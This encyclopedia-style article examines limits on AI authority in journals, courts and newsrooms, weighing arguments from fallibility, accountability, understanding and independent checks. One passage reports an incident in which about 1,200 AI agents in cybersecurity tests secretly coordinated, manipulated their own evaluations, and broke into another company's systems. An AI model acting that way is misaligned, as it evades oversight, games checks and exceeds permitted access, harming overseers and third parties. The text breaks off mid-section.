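# Limits on AI authority in science, journalism and law

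## What it means for AI to have authority over knowledge

Limits on AI authority are rules that keep an artificial intelligence (AI) system from making the final decision on what an institution treats as true, or that hold a named person responsible for the result. Journals, courts, newsrooms and encyclopedias have all had to consider whether they need such rules. The rules range from barring AI from certain positions to only requiring people to disclose that they used it.

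A source has *epistemic authority* when others accept its word as a reason to believe something, as patients accept a doctor's diagnosis. It has *final authority* when it can settle a question so that nobody else in the institution can reopen it. A source can have a great deal of epistemic authority without any final authority, and much of the argument about AI comes from confusing the two.

### How a claim becomes accepted knowledge

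Sanger (2026), in *Knowledge in an Age of Black Boxes*, calls the arrangements through which people get what they take to be knowledge "epistemic institutions", a term that goes back to the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, counts Wikipedia and AI systems among the recent ones. The older institutions all follow roughly the same procedure. Someone makes a claim, someone else tests it against a standard, and a person who holds the right office declares that it has passed. Others then rely on the claim without repeating the test.

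When a mathematician submits a proof to a journal, the editor sends it to specialist referees, who look for errors. If they find none that matter, the editor accepts the paper and other mathematicians start to build on the theorem. A newspaper editor who receives a story that a mayor took a bribe asks the reporter who the sources are, has a colleague confirm the payment, and publishes the story under the newspaper's name.

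The court example is a real case. In 1922 Thomas Walker was holding rents from land in Washington that had belonged to Silas Holmes, and two sides of the Holmes family claimed the money. Walker asked a court to choose between them, and the answer depended on how to read Holmes's will. The trial court read it in favour of a nephew and Holmes's brothers and sisters, and against Lorenzo Allen, the only surviving descendant. The ruling made one side's reading of the will legally binding on both, and a second court soon relied on it.

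A court has final authority in the strict sense once no further appeal is possible. Science and journalism do not, because a journal can retract a paper and a newspaper can print a correction years later.

AI systems can now do much of this work well. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that language models can generate a decent and sometimes excellent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and announced it on November 20, 2026. Alpöge released millions of lines of code with the announcement, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. The code is a *formal proof*, a mathematical proof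 written in a computer language (here Lean) so that a small program can check every step. News reports of the announcement treated the result as unconfirmed. A day later, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In law, the legal scholar Eric Posner and collaborators gave AI models and human judges a hard problem about which jurisdiction's law applied. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes wrong, while the models made no mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* AI systems still fail at some tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Stanford HAI's *Legal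 AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) counts more than 1,700 legal cases involving *hallucination*, false content that an AI system presents as fact. But many of the limits would apply just as much to a system that never erred.

### Four roles for AI

An AI system can produce a claim, advise on it, certify it or make the final decision about it. A rule on AI authority should depend on which of these steps the system takes over.

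| Role | In a journal | In a court | In a newsroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing | writes a proof or a manuscript | drafts a lawyer's filing | writes an article |
| Advising | points a referee to a doubtful step | tells a judge what a word in a contract usually means | suggests an angle or a headline |
| Certifying | vouches that the paper is sound | confirms that the cited cases exist and support the argument | clears the facts for publication |
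| Deciding finally | accepts or rejects, and no editor can overrule it | gives a judgment that nobody can appeal | publishes, and no editor can stop or correct it |

The same program can fill any of these rows, since the role depends on what people do with the output. Production is already common. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of published US news articles. Advice is also common. Avery (2026) recalls that Lord Justice Colin Birss of the British Court of Appeal spoke publicly in 2023 about using generative AI to help draft judicial opinions. A US appellate judge disclosed asking a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge found the answer helpful, though the outcome of the case did not depend on it.

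Neither judge delegated the decision. *Delegation* means letting someone or something else make a judgment that one was appointed to make oneself, and getting help with the judgment doesn't count. The difference is hard to see from outside, because a judge signs the same document whether the draft was adopted after hard thought or without being read. *Human oversight* is an arrangement in which a person reviews AI output and has the power to reject or change it. It keeps a system out of the last row of the table, but whether it also keeps the system from certifying depends on how much reviewing the person does.

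Most disputes concern certifying and deciding. Panelists at a Harvard Law School event agreed that language models should not be the final arbiter of a legal dispute, though several said the tools were already used in legal practice and were sometimes useful there. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that most publishers similarly follow the Committee on Publication Ethics in refusing to list AI tools as authors, because a tool cannot take responsibility. This rule concerns the author's name, which serves among other things as a guarantee, and does not by itself stop anyone from using AI to find the result. The post's example is a paper on a geometry problem of Paul Erdős that lists only "OpenAI" as its author. The disagreement it reports was about whether to single out the employees who prompted the model and checked the proof, not about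 whether a machine should have been looking for proofs.

The use of AI to produce knowledge also has critics. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed statements of AI use. The essay is part of a series that starts from the premise that AI has made papers easy to produce, while refereeing them still takes a lot of work. This concern is still largely about certification, since the number of papers would matter much less if checking them took no effort.

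### Authority that is earned and authority that comes with an office

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates theoretical authorities, whose judgments are reasons to believe something (such as a doctor's diagnosis), from practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act (such as a speed limit). Most theorists hold that a legitimate directive binds because of its source and not its content. A driver has to keep to 55 miles an hour because the right body set that limit, even if 60 would have been wiser.

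AI can earn theoretical authority. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) uses the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of an epistemic authority, which is relative to a person and a domain. The person must correctly believe that the source is able and prepared to help them reach some goal of knowledge, and that ability must come from the source's being much better placed than they are. A system may therefore be an authority on chest X-rays for a family doctor but not for a specialist.

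One view of how far users should defer to an AI system is that its verdict should replace their own reasons altogether. The argument is that if a source reliably does better than its users, mixing in their own judgment will on average make the result worse. Lange thinks this goes wrong with AI in particular, because a system's reasoning is opaque and its past success leads users to assume that it has already considered whatever they know. Lange instead treats the output as one strong reason among others. Users should normally defer, but should hold back or think again in four situations: the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or repeated error, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or they know something that the system plausibly did not take into account. All four concern evidence, and a system with this kind of authority gains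 more of it through a good record and loses it if the record turns bad.

The authority of an office can make a decision binding even when it is wrong, as the dispute over the Holmes will shows. A court read the will as giving the relatives the rents from a piece of land, and Allen appealed. While that appeal was pending, the relatives sued for the land itself, relied on the first court's reading, and won. Allen did not appeal the second judgment. In 1927 the appeal court rejected the first court's reading and the rents went to Allen, who then sued to get the land back. The US Supreme Court refused in 1932. Justice Sutherland wrote for the majority that a judgment no court has set aside binds the parties on the points it decided, "whether the decision be right or wrong". Allen therefore kept the rents and the relatives kept the land, on contradictory readings of the same will. Justice Cardozo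 dissented and would have returned the land because the relatives had won it through an error, but he accepted that the court in the land case had to follow the first reading while it stood.

Lawyers call this rule *res judicata*, a matter already judged. The U.S. Supreme Court applied it again in 1981, in *Federated Department Stores, Inc v. Moitie*, to judgments that may well have been wrong. Justice Robert Jackson gave the best-known description of holding such power when he wrote that the justices are "infallible only because we are final", in an opinion that the Federal Judicial Center's *Brown v. Allen* (2020) reprints.

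No test score can make an AI system a judge, because someone has to appoint it. The appointment makes the system's mistakes binding along with its correct decisions. Posner, whose experiments found the models more consistent than the judges, still wants a person to decide cases that could go either way, to "flip the coin so we can argue about it". This view is open to dispute, but higher accuracy would not refute it.

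AI can also gain authority without anyone appointing it or checking its record. *How should AI knowledge be governed?* (2026) describes students who rely on AI systems to judge whether they have understood a subject and what to study next, although no school has authorised the systems to assess anyone. The paper calls this de facto epistemic authority. It is the hardest kind to regulate because nobody made a decision to grant it.

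### What a limit protects

*FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) treats editorial authority as a combination of decision rights (who chooses what gets published), epistemic warrant (whose claims count as legitimate knowledge) and responsibility (who can be held accountable for the outcome). In the bribery story, the editor has all three. The editor chooses to run it, has the professional standing that leads readers to believe it, and takes the blame if it is false. The same breakdown applies to a journal editor or a judge with little change.

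AI tends to separate the three. Sorrentino and colleagues argue that editorial judgment in newsrooms is gradually shifting to language models, although no policy grants it to them. One cause is *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it deserves. Another is that a model can imitate a newspaper's house style, which normally signals that an editor has already reviewed the text. Reworking a machine draft can also take more effort than writing from scratch, so the first framing tends to survive. Journalists remain responsible for the text but have less control over it. The evidence for this is suggestive. The paper is an interpretive review of about 200 publications, and Sorrentino and colleagues acknowledge that another team might have organised the same material differently.

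*Accountability* is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a claim or decision, correct it, and bear the consequences if it is wrong. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026), a study of how education researchers write about AI, lists what a genuine relationship of responsibility involves: someone who bears it, a claim or decision that it covers, an expected action, a standard, an audience with a right to reasons, and some consequence or redress if the bearer fails. An AI system can be given a claim to check and a standard to check it by, but the bearer and the consequence are still missing.

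### Four kinds of limit

The simplest limit is a *ban on a role*. The publishers' rule, for instance, bars AI from being an author, however much of the paper it wrote. The rule lets AI do the work but withholds responsibility and the warrant that goes with it.

A *reserved task* protects decision rights by allowing only a human to perform it, such as deciding a case or approving a paper. The Harvard panelists held that a model should not be the final arbiter, and final decisions would become a reserved task if a legislature or a court wrote that view into a rule. Such a rule is harder to draft than a ban on a role, because the drafters have to say where the task begins. A judge who asks a model to weigh the evidence breaks the rule if deciding a case includes weighing evidence, but not if it means only giving the ruling.

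A *required human signature* makes a particular person answer for the result, whoever or whatever produced it. *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes criteria of this sort from the Association for Computing Machinery, a large publisher of computer science. Every author must be an identifiable human being who is accountable for the contents. The association allows pen names only if it has accurate contact details, and it does not currently permit collective authorship. A paper signed "OpenAI" would fail both the requirement for a human author and the rule against collective authorship. The criteria also bar AI authors, so one text can impose two kinds of limit. A signature firmly establishes who is responsible, but it does not by itself ensure that the signer has read what they signed.

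A *disclosure rule* requires people to say whether and how they used AI. Kretschmer gives a good example at the start, disclosing that GPT-5.6 Sol helped to find and check facts, search for legal precedents, recall half-remembered words and assemble the bibliography, and that a human did all the writing. A rule like this doesn't shift any decisions from AI to people. It lets readers know how much they are trusting AI, provided that the author is honest and they read the disclosure.

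## The arguments for limits and the objections to them

Limits on AI authority have drawbacks. A journal that insists on human referees will publish some correct results later than it could have, and a court that leaves every judgment to judges keeps their inconsistencies. People who think the limits are worth these drawbacks give four main reasons: any source can be wrong, somebody has to answer for a claim, people need to understand what they rely on, and an institution needs independent checks and decisions that the public can accept as legitimate. These reasons support different rules, and some will weaken as AI improves.

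### Any source can be wrong

The case for keeping every authority open to challenge is much older than computers. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that whoever silences an opinion assumes their own infallibility, because they settle the question for other people without letting them hear the other side. He thought people could act confidently on their beliefs as long as everyone else remained free to attack them. His example was Newton's physics, which people could trust because critics had been free to question it. Physicists later strengthened the example by finding that Newton's laws break down at very high speeds.

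The philosopher Karl Popper argued in his 1960 lecture *On the Sources of Knowledge and of Ignorance* that it was a mistake to search for a trustworthy source of knowledge, as philosophers had long done in debating whether the senses or reason deserved more trust. He thought people should welcome claims from any source, treat no source as an authority, and concentrate on finding and removing errors.

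In *Kindly Inquisitors* (1993), the journalist Jonathan Rauch turned this outlook into two rules. The first, that no one gets the final say, means that a statement counts as knowledge only if someone could in principle show it to be false, and only while it survives attempts to do so. The second, that no one has personal authority, means that a check counts only if it gives the same result regardless of who does the checking and where the claim came from.

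Applied to AI, the argument is short:

1. Any source can be wrong, however good its record.
2. An institution can correct a mistake only if someone is still able and allowed to challenge it.
3. Institutions should be able to correct their mistakes.
4. Therefore no source, and so no AI system, should have final authority.

An obvious objection to the argument from fallibility is that it limits human referees and editors equally, because they are fallible too. Rauch's rule against personal authority even protects AI to some extent, since a mathematician who rejects a proof because a model wrote it is judging the source and not the proof. Courts have final authority even though, as Justice Jackson admitted, they make mistakes. If people can live with fallible final judges, fallibility alone can't disqualify a machine.

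Defenders of limits can accept the symmetry and reply that human authorities work among other people who can contradict them, and that AI may displace those people too. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) points out that earlier research tools automated particular steps and left humans to judge the results. AI can perform the whole cycle, including the criticism through which people would otherwise have noticed its errors. The same thing can happen in a single office. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) gives the example of an insurer that uses an AI filter to decide which medical bills to pay. The patient probably learns only that the cost of care has gone up and cannot tell whether there was a good reason, so a right to object is of little use to them.

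A court's final judgment ends the dispute between the parties because disputes have to end at some point, but a later court can still reject its reasoning in another case. There is no comparable need to settle a scientific question permanently.

The argument therefore supports a modest limit. It rules out an AI editor that nobody can overrule, and it requires institutions to give reasons and allow some form of appeal. The challenger need not be human. A second AI system that found the error would meet Mill's and Popper's concerns just as well, so requiring a person in the process needs a further reason.

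### Somebody has to answer

The New Atlantis' *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution* describes a highway shooting in Albuquerque, New Mexico, in June 2021. Someone in a car opened fire near a sheriff's deputy and the driver got away, though police later made an arrest. The deputy's dashboard camera recorded the shots but not the suspect. No bullet hit the deputy's car, contrary to early news reports.

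The prosecutor could have charged attempted murder, but New Mexico law requires proof of a deliberate intent to kill, and its courts do not presume that intent from the firing of a gun. The defence could have told a jury that these were warning shots, or even fireworks. The prosecutor instead charged aggravated assault on a peace officer, which carried a comparable sentence and could be proved with the evidence, and the suspect was convicted. None of this reasoning appears in the complaint or indictment, but the prosecutor had signed the charge and so had to defend it against motions, prove it to a jury and explain it on any appeal.

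The argument from accountability generalises from cases like this one:

1. A claim or decision that others must rely on should come with someone whom they can question, and who stands to lose something if it is wrong.
2. An AI system has no reputation, licence or liberty to lose.
3. Therefore a person must answer for whatever the system contributes.

An opponent can accept both premises and still resist the conclusion, because the company behind an AI system has plenty to lose. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) proposes holding the identifiable people or organisations that operate AI agents accountable, backed by records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. Similarly, nobody expects an aircraft's autopilot to have a reputation, and the manufacturer is accountable if it fails. A more radical opponent would reject the first premise, arguing that blame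 is only a means of keeping people careful. If a system has a long record of very few errors, that record already provides the assurance that the threat of punishment was meant to provide.

The reply to the radical version is that a record describes many cases, while a person affected by a decision has only one. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a tax office that demands $100,000 in back taxes based on an AI system's output. The officials do not know exactly how the system reached the figure, but they assume it is free of bias and arithmetical error. Even if they are right, the taxpayer would have no explanation to contest. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, whom Hartzog and Silbey quote, write that "justice is administered not on averages but in individual cases".

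The proposal to hold the company responsible is harder to answer. A company can pay compensation and repair its model, but it is less well placed to explain why a particular defendant should face a particular charge. The New Atlantis article notes that AI vendors currently disclaim responsibility in their terms of use, but a legislature could change those terms, and engineers could make the model's decisions easier to explain. The article objects that language models leave no audit trail, have no named authority behind them and offer no way to correct a mistake. Its proposed remedies include systems that always give the same result for the same facts and let a prosecutor reconstruct how they reached it. If such systems existed, only the named authority would still be missing, and somebody would have to take on that role.

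Human accountability is also weaker than the argument suggests. The US Supreme Court held in *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976) that people cannot sue prosecutors for damages over the decision to bring a charge. The Albuquerque prosecutor could have lost the case, and perhaps a promotion, but would not have had to compensate anyone. A software company that was liable for its errors might have more at stake than the official who relied on its software.

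The argument is best read as a case for requiring an identifiable person or body to accept responsibility for a result before others rely on it, and to know enough to defend it. This need for accountability is also the main reason publishers give for refusing to list AI as an author. The argument does not show that AI should be kept out of the work itself.

### People need to understand what they rely on

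Mill also worried that when nobody disputes an opinion, even a true one, people forget the reasons for it, and it becomes a "dead dogma" that they can repeat but not explain. Heidari and Mohseni, a computer scientist and a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, start from a similar thought. They imagine an oracle that gives a correct answer to every question, such as a vaccine for a new virus or a proof of an old conjecture, but never explains why it is correct. They say people should use the answers, but that in a world that depended on the oracle, no one could explain why the vaccine worked, or carry on if the oracle disappeared.

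They deliberately assume that AI already does the main work of science better than people do, with fewer mistakes, less bias and less effort, so that their case cannot depend on AI's present flaws. It can be set out like this:

1. One indispensable aim of science is that humanity should understand the world, in the service of human ends.
2. Correct results that no human can explain or contest do not achieve this aim.
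3. If AI takes over research without restriction, such results will accumulate and people will lose the skills they would need to understand them.
4. Therefore researchers should give a task to AI only if the scientific community can still understand, defend and contest the results, and will keep the skills to do so.

They mean a collective understanding, so no single scientist has to grasp everything. It also has to last, so each generation must teach it to the next. It consists of being able to explain a claim, to challenge and reject it, and to keep doing the work without depending on one particular AI system. They think it will often remain possible to explain AI results, and that over-reliance is more likely to damage the other two abilities.

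Supporters of limits value understanding partly for its own sake. They also argue that people who understand a system can notice when it fails, and that a society cannot govern itself unless it can contest the things it depends on. This last reason also supports requiring accountable people to decide which questions matter and what the findings mean.

The evidence for the third premise is still thin. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people learned a new programming library. Those who had AI help understood the library less well afterwards, were worse at finding bugs, and saved no significant time. The experiment measured short-term effects on individual learners, while the premise concerns whole fields over decades. Mathematics better illustrates how the results might accumulate. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer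 science, many with formal proofs. A computer can confirm that such a proof is correct before anyone understands it, and even a mathematician who checks each line may learn that the theorem holds without learning why. Heidari and Mohseni would label these results "verified" but not yet "understood", and would have researchers disclose this in papers that rely on them.

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) had reached a similar conclusion from the theory of knowledge. A belief can be justified because it came from a reliable source, or because the believer has good reasons for it. Hila argued that language models offer only the first kind of justification, and that people have less incentive to work out the reasons themselves as the models become more reliable. Hila also held that the models only pass on information whose basis other people have established.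 That claim is no longer true of models that find new proofs, such as the one behind OpenAI's October results, but the argument about incentives does not depend on it.

The most serious objection comes from the philosopher John Hardwig's 1985 article *Epistemic Dependence*, which describes a physics paper with 99 authors. No one person could have done the whole experiment, and many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper had been obtained. Hardwig concluded that scientists are often right to believe what they cannot check, because insisting on checking everything would leave them with cruder and less reliable beliefs. If physicists already trust colleagues in this way, it is unclear why trusting an AI system should be any worse. A recent paper by Ortmann, which Heidari and Mohseni discuss, makes this argument and holds that relying on AI requires only that its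 reliability has been established.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that Hardwig's physicists did collectively understand the experiment. Anyone who doubted a number could ask the person who had produced it. When an AI system produces a result that no human understands, there may be nobody to ask. The proof of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any flat map, is an intermediate case. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check more cases than any person could, and mathematicians debated whether this was really a proof. They came to accept it partly because people had designed the overall strategy and understood the program. An AI-generated proof may have no strategy that any human understands.

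This answers Hardwig only for those who accept the first premise. Someone who values science mainly for cures may see no reason to delay them for the sake of understanding. If AI working alone could cure a disease years sooner, people would die because of a rule that slowed it down. Heidari and Mohseni concede that if a treatment succeeds in clinical trials, it can go to patients before anyone knows how it works, as general anaesthesia did for more than a century and as lithium still does. They also concede that in an exceptional emergency, scientists could leave the research itself entirely to AI, provided that the people affected or their representatives approve this democratically, the researchers disclose it, and the results get priority for later study. And they admit that money spent on explaining results that already work is not spent on finding new ones.

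With these concessions, the argument restricts what scientists may call understood, and how they train their successors, much more than it restricts what society may use. It also leaves researchers a lot of freedom. In the statement on AI use, Heidari discloses that the wording of the paper's central definition and of its test for delegation began as suggestions from the AI model Claude. This is consistent with the test as long as Heidari and the paper's coauthor can defend the wording themselves.

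### Independent checks and legitimate decisions

Journals ask several referees to read a paper because one may notice what another has missed. The benefit depends on the referees making different mistakes, and it shrinks if they all consult the same AI model:

1. Several checkers catch more errors than one only to the extent that they miss different things.
2. Checkers who rely on the same model tend to miss the same things.
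3. Therefore an institution whose members all rely on the same model has fewer real checks than it appears to have.

If three referees each miss 10% of the errors in the papers they read, and their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three instead accept the verdict of one model that misses 10%, they all miss the same 10%, although the editor still receives three reports. The table shows how many of 10,000 errors would get through in each case and in two cases in between.

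| How the three referees work | Errors that all three miss | Out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, each missing 10% | 0.1% | 10 |
| Accepting the verdict of one model (which misses 10%) on a tenth of the errors, and independently on the rest | 1.09% | 109 |
| Always accepting the verdict of a model that misses 2% | 2% | 200 |
| Always accepting the verdict of a model that misses 10% | 10% | 1,000 |

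The ideal figure of 0.1% rises elevenfold even if the referees defer to the model on only one error in ten. The model that misses 2% of errors misses a fifth as many as any one referee, but still lets through twenty times as many as three referees working independently. It would have to miss no more than 0.1% to match them. Three real referees would miss more than 0.1%, however, because people trained in the same methods share blind spots and some errors are hard for everyone to see.

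AI agents can also lose their independence by coordinating with each other. Törnberg describes a July 2026 incident involving about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get information about the tests. If an editor asked a hundred such agents for separate opinions, those opinions might not be independent.

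A critic could answer that this is a reason to vary the models rather than to prefer people. Törnberg proposes choosing AI reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each assessment before the reviewers see one another's. This should help to the extent that the models differ, but Törnberg warns that agents that look separate may share an underlying model, training data and systematic errors. Reserving the task for humans would not solve the problem either, because three people who sign their reports after asking the same model amount to a single check. The argument therefore supports a rule requiring variety.

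Variety is hard to achieve if only a few firms supply the models. Heidari and Mohseni point out that those firms' design choices would then make some scientific questions easier to pursue than others, and they recommend publicly governed or open models for research. The concern is about power as much as error, because a company whose model advised most referees and newsrooms could influence what counts as established in science and journalism without having a formal role in either.

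The concern about legitimacy would remain even if every model were different and every answer correct. People have reason to accept an institution's decisions partly because those affected could take part in reaching them, or could at least argue with the people who did. A decision that a machine makes alone lacks this basis, so an institution that hands its decisions to a machine gives up part of its claim to be obeyed. Heidari and Mohseni compare this with an election. Even if an AI system could predict the result with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting.

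Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, give the most sweeping version of this argument, concluding that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions". They define an institution as the shared norms and roles that organise a field such as law, medicine or journalism. They argue that these survive because people learn them from one another, argue over them and gradually change them, and that AI interferes with this process by letting skills decay, removing the points at which someone could object, and isolating colleagues from each other. As an example of what could disappear, they cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch, which turned out to be a system error.

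*AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy* (Wihbey, 2024) describes how the damage might happen even if an AI system did its job well. Wihbey imagines an American region that has lost its newspapers, where entrepreneurs set up an AI news service that reads government reports, emails residents for comment and deliberately quotes neglected groups. Its stories are fairly reliable, if a bit dull, and Wihbey grants that this may well be better than no news at all. But the service also decides which events matter. Residents adjust their opinions to what they read, and the service then reports those opinions as the views of the community. Eventually it becomes difficult to find out what people would have thought without the service, an outcome Wihbey calls epistemic capture. Wihbey acknowledges that human journalists shape opinion too. The example is a thought experiment with no measurements behind it,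 but it identifies a problem that fact-checking would not solve, since every story could be true.

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, responded to Hartzog and Silbey by asking, in essence, "compared to what?" He argues that they describe institutions as they are meant to work, while real ones often fall short. For someone who cannot afford a lawyer, the alternative to imperfect AI advice is no advice. In a review of the exchange for the legal journal Jotwell, Paul Horwitz adds that institutions were losing their authority well before AI. His example is the *New York Times* in 2020, when reporters forced a dispute over the opinion pages, which they did not work on, and the publisher gave in.

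Heidari and Mohseni face the same objection about science, where researchers and funders already choose most questions with little public input. They reply that the public's small role is a reason to involve more people rather than none. That seems right, but it doesn't help the person without a lawyer. Horwitz suggests that the two sides disagree about method. Perlman weighs harms against benefits for each use of AI, while Hartzog and Silbey think the possible loss is so large and hard to reverse that precaution should come first.

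The evidence does not support Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI is a death sentence for institutions. They rely mostly on theory and selected examples. Their view that AI can only look backwards and rarely produces an original idea is difficult to maintain after its recent results in mathematics. Their argument that AI removes opportunities to object is much stronger and does not depend on that view. It matters most for decisions on which people's values differ, such as how severely to punish a crime or which diseases to study first, but it gives no reason to stop AI from checking citations.

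### A rival proposal: authority that depends on performance

Törnberg, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, proposes designing scientific institutions specifically for AI agents and testing the designs by experiment, because existing institutions grew up around human limits. Papers took a long time to write, which kept the number of submissions down, and researchers had reputations to protect. AI agents can write papers very quickly, and an operator can copy or replace them at will. Giving agents the old roles of author and reviewer does not establish which rules should govern them.

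Under this proposal, nobody would hold editorial authority permanently. An AI agent could act as an editor if its record of reviews and decisions was good enough, and it would lose the position if the record got worse. It would have to publish each decision and the reasons for it, and an independent appeal could overturn the decision. The operator would be accountable for the agent's conduct. People would still decide the goals of research and which risks are acceptable, and agents could work within those bounds without asking permission for each step.

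Supporters can fairly say that the proposal follows Rauch's rules more closely than a rule that reserves editing for humans. No editor gets the final say, because every decision is open to appeal, and no editor has personal authority, because the position depends on results. A human-only rule gives authority to a poor human editor even when a machine would do the job better. The proposal also builds on the idea that AI can earn authority within a domain, and it adds a way to take that authority back.

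Törnberg has built a small version called MoltJournal, a journal for autonomous research agents. Operators are accountable for their agents, and reviewing is tied to the right to publish. The journal judges a paper's soundness separately from its importance and keeps a public log of its decisions. Törnberg presents it as an illustration, not as proof that the design works. The suggested tests would give matched groups of agents the same tasks under different rules. They could include manuscripts with known errors, to see which rules help agents catch more of them.

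Törnberg acknowledges that editors whom a journal judges by a score may learn to edit for the score, that established evaluators may accumulate power, and that an appeal may repeat the original bias unless an independent body hears it. Performance is also hard to measure when no one knows the right answer. An evaluator can be tested with an error planted in a proof, but there is no answer key for how long a sentence should be or which story belongs on the front page, so a "good record" on such questions would largely mean agreement with earlier decisions.

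Selecting for performance may also reduce independence, because if every journal appoints the agent with the best record, they may all end up with the same model. The table above shows how much harm that could do. Törnberg separately recommends a mixture of models, but an institution that also selected for performance would sometimes have to replace its best reviewer with a worse one that makes different mistakes. A good record also wouldn't answer the argument from understanding, since an AI editor could be right every time and still run a journal full of papers that no human can explain.

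### What greater accuracy would change

The fallibility argument for having people review each AI decision weakens as AI gets better. Suppose an AI system gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and a human reviewer catches half of the mistakes but also overturns 2% of the correct decisions. The review removes 50 errors and adds 18, so the total falls to 68. If the system gets only 10 decisions wrong, the same reviewer removes 5 errors and adds about 20, so the total rises to about 25. With these figures, review adds more errors than it removes once the system's error rate drops below about 4%. A right of appeal would still be worth having, since new evidence can turn up after any decision, but routine human review would need some other justification.

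Independence also matters less as models improve, but its importance declines more slowly, because a shared model has to be far better than the individuals it replaces to make up for the lost variety. Greater accuracy would not reduce the concentration of power, since more institutions would probably adopt a model that was clearly the best.

Accountability does not depend on error rates. The New Atlantis argues that better models make the problem worse, because fluent legal writing becomes easier to mistake for a judgment that somebody is prepared to defend. A change in law or custom could weaken the argument. Legislators could make operators fully liable. Heidari and Mohseni accept that communities decide who has the standing to be held responsible, and that communities have changed their minds before. They write that if future AI systems could answer for their claims as scientists do, it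 would be hard to refuse them that standing.

The argument from understanding is the one its defenders designed to hold even if AI improves, and most of it does. One reason people need to understand a system is to catch its failures. Heidari and Mohseni say this reason would count for less if people could confirm by other means that the system is reliable and pursues the right aims, but understanding would be just as valuable for its own sake and for self-government. The third premise, about the loss of skills, may even become more plausible as AI improves. Hartzog and Silbey observe that when AI is usually right, the people around it get less practice and their employers value them less.

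Some arguments about legitimacy apply only to current AI, while others apply to any AI. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises Hartzog and Silbey's paper but notes that its criticism applies to current approaches, not to every possible AI. That is true of their complaints about opaque systems, which might not apply to a system that could explain itself, but not of the comparison with an election, because even a perfect prediction isn't a vote.

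The reason for a limit affects whether it must be reconsidered as AI improves. If a court bans AI from a task because it invents cases, the court will have to reconsider when AI stops inventing them. That improvement would not undermine a ban based on the parties' entitlement to reasons from someone who can be held to them, but the court would have to make sure that its judges actually give such reasons.

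## Scientific journals: AI may not be an author

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and journals first needed a limit on AI authorship because several papers named it as a co-author that winter. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* describes the two extremes of the debate that followed. Jenkins and Lin argued that an AI system could be an author if it had made a substantial contribution. Thorp, the editor of the journal *Science*, wanted to keep AI out of the preparation of manuscripts. Most journals took a position in between, allowing authors to use AI if they disclose it but not to list it as an author.

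The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers, took the position that AI may not be an author in a statement that Oklahoma State University's *Publisher Policies* dates to February 13, 2023. COPE argued that an AI tool cannot take responsibility and, because it is not a legal entity, cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. Human authors are therefore fully responsible for the manuscript, including any parts that AI produced, and liable for breaches of publication ethics.

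A letter published online the same day, *NLP systems such as ChatGPT cannot be listed as an author* (2023), pointed out that AI systems would fail the authorship criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations thousands of journals follow. ICMJE added the ban to its recommendations later in 2023. Its next update added guidance for editors and reviewers, according to The Publication Plan's *ICMJE recommendations update 2024* (2024). In January 2026, ICMJE gave AI its own section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* (2026), which tells authors not to list AI as an author or cite it as one.

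### The four authorship criteria

ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four criteria, all of which an author must meet. A scenario in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) helps show whether an AI system would meet them. A scientist gives a project to an AI research agent, a program that can plan and carry out research without direct supervision. The agent directs other programs and laboratory robots, and hires a few people for jobs the robots can't do. Two weeks later it has analysed the data and drafted a paper, which the scientist reads, revises and approves.

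An author must have contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data. The agent did most of this, so it meets the contribution requirement.

*Writing.* An author must have drafted the work or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content. The agent wrote the draft and passes again.

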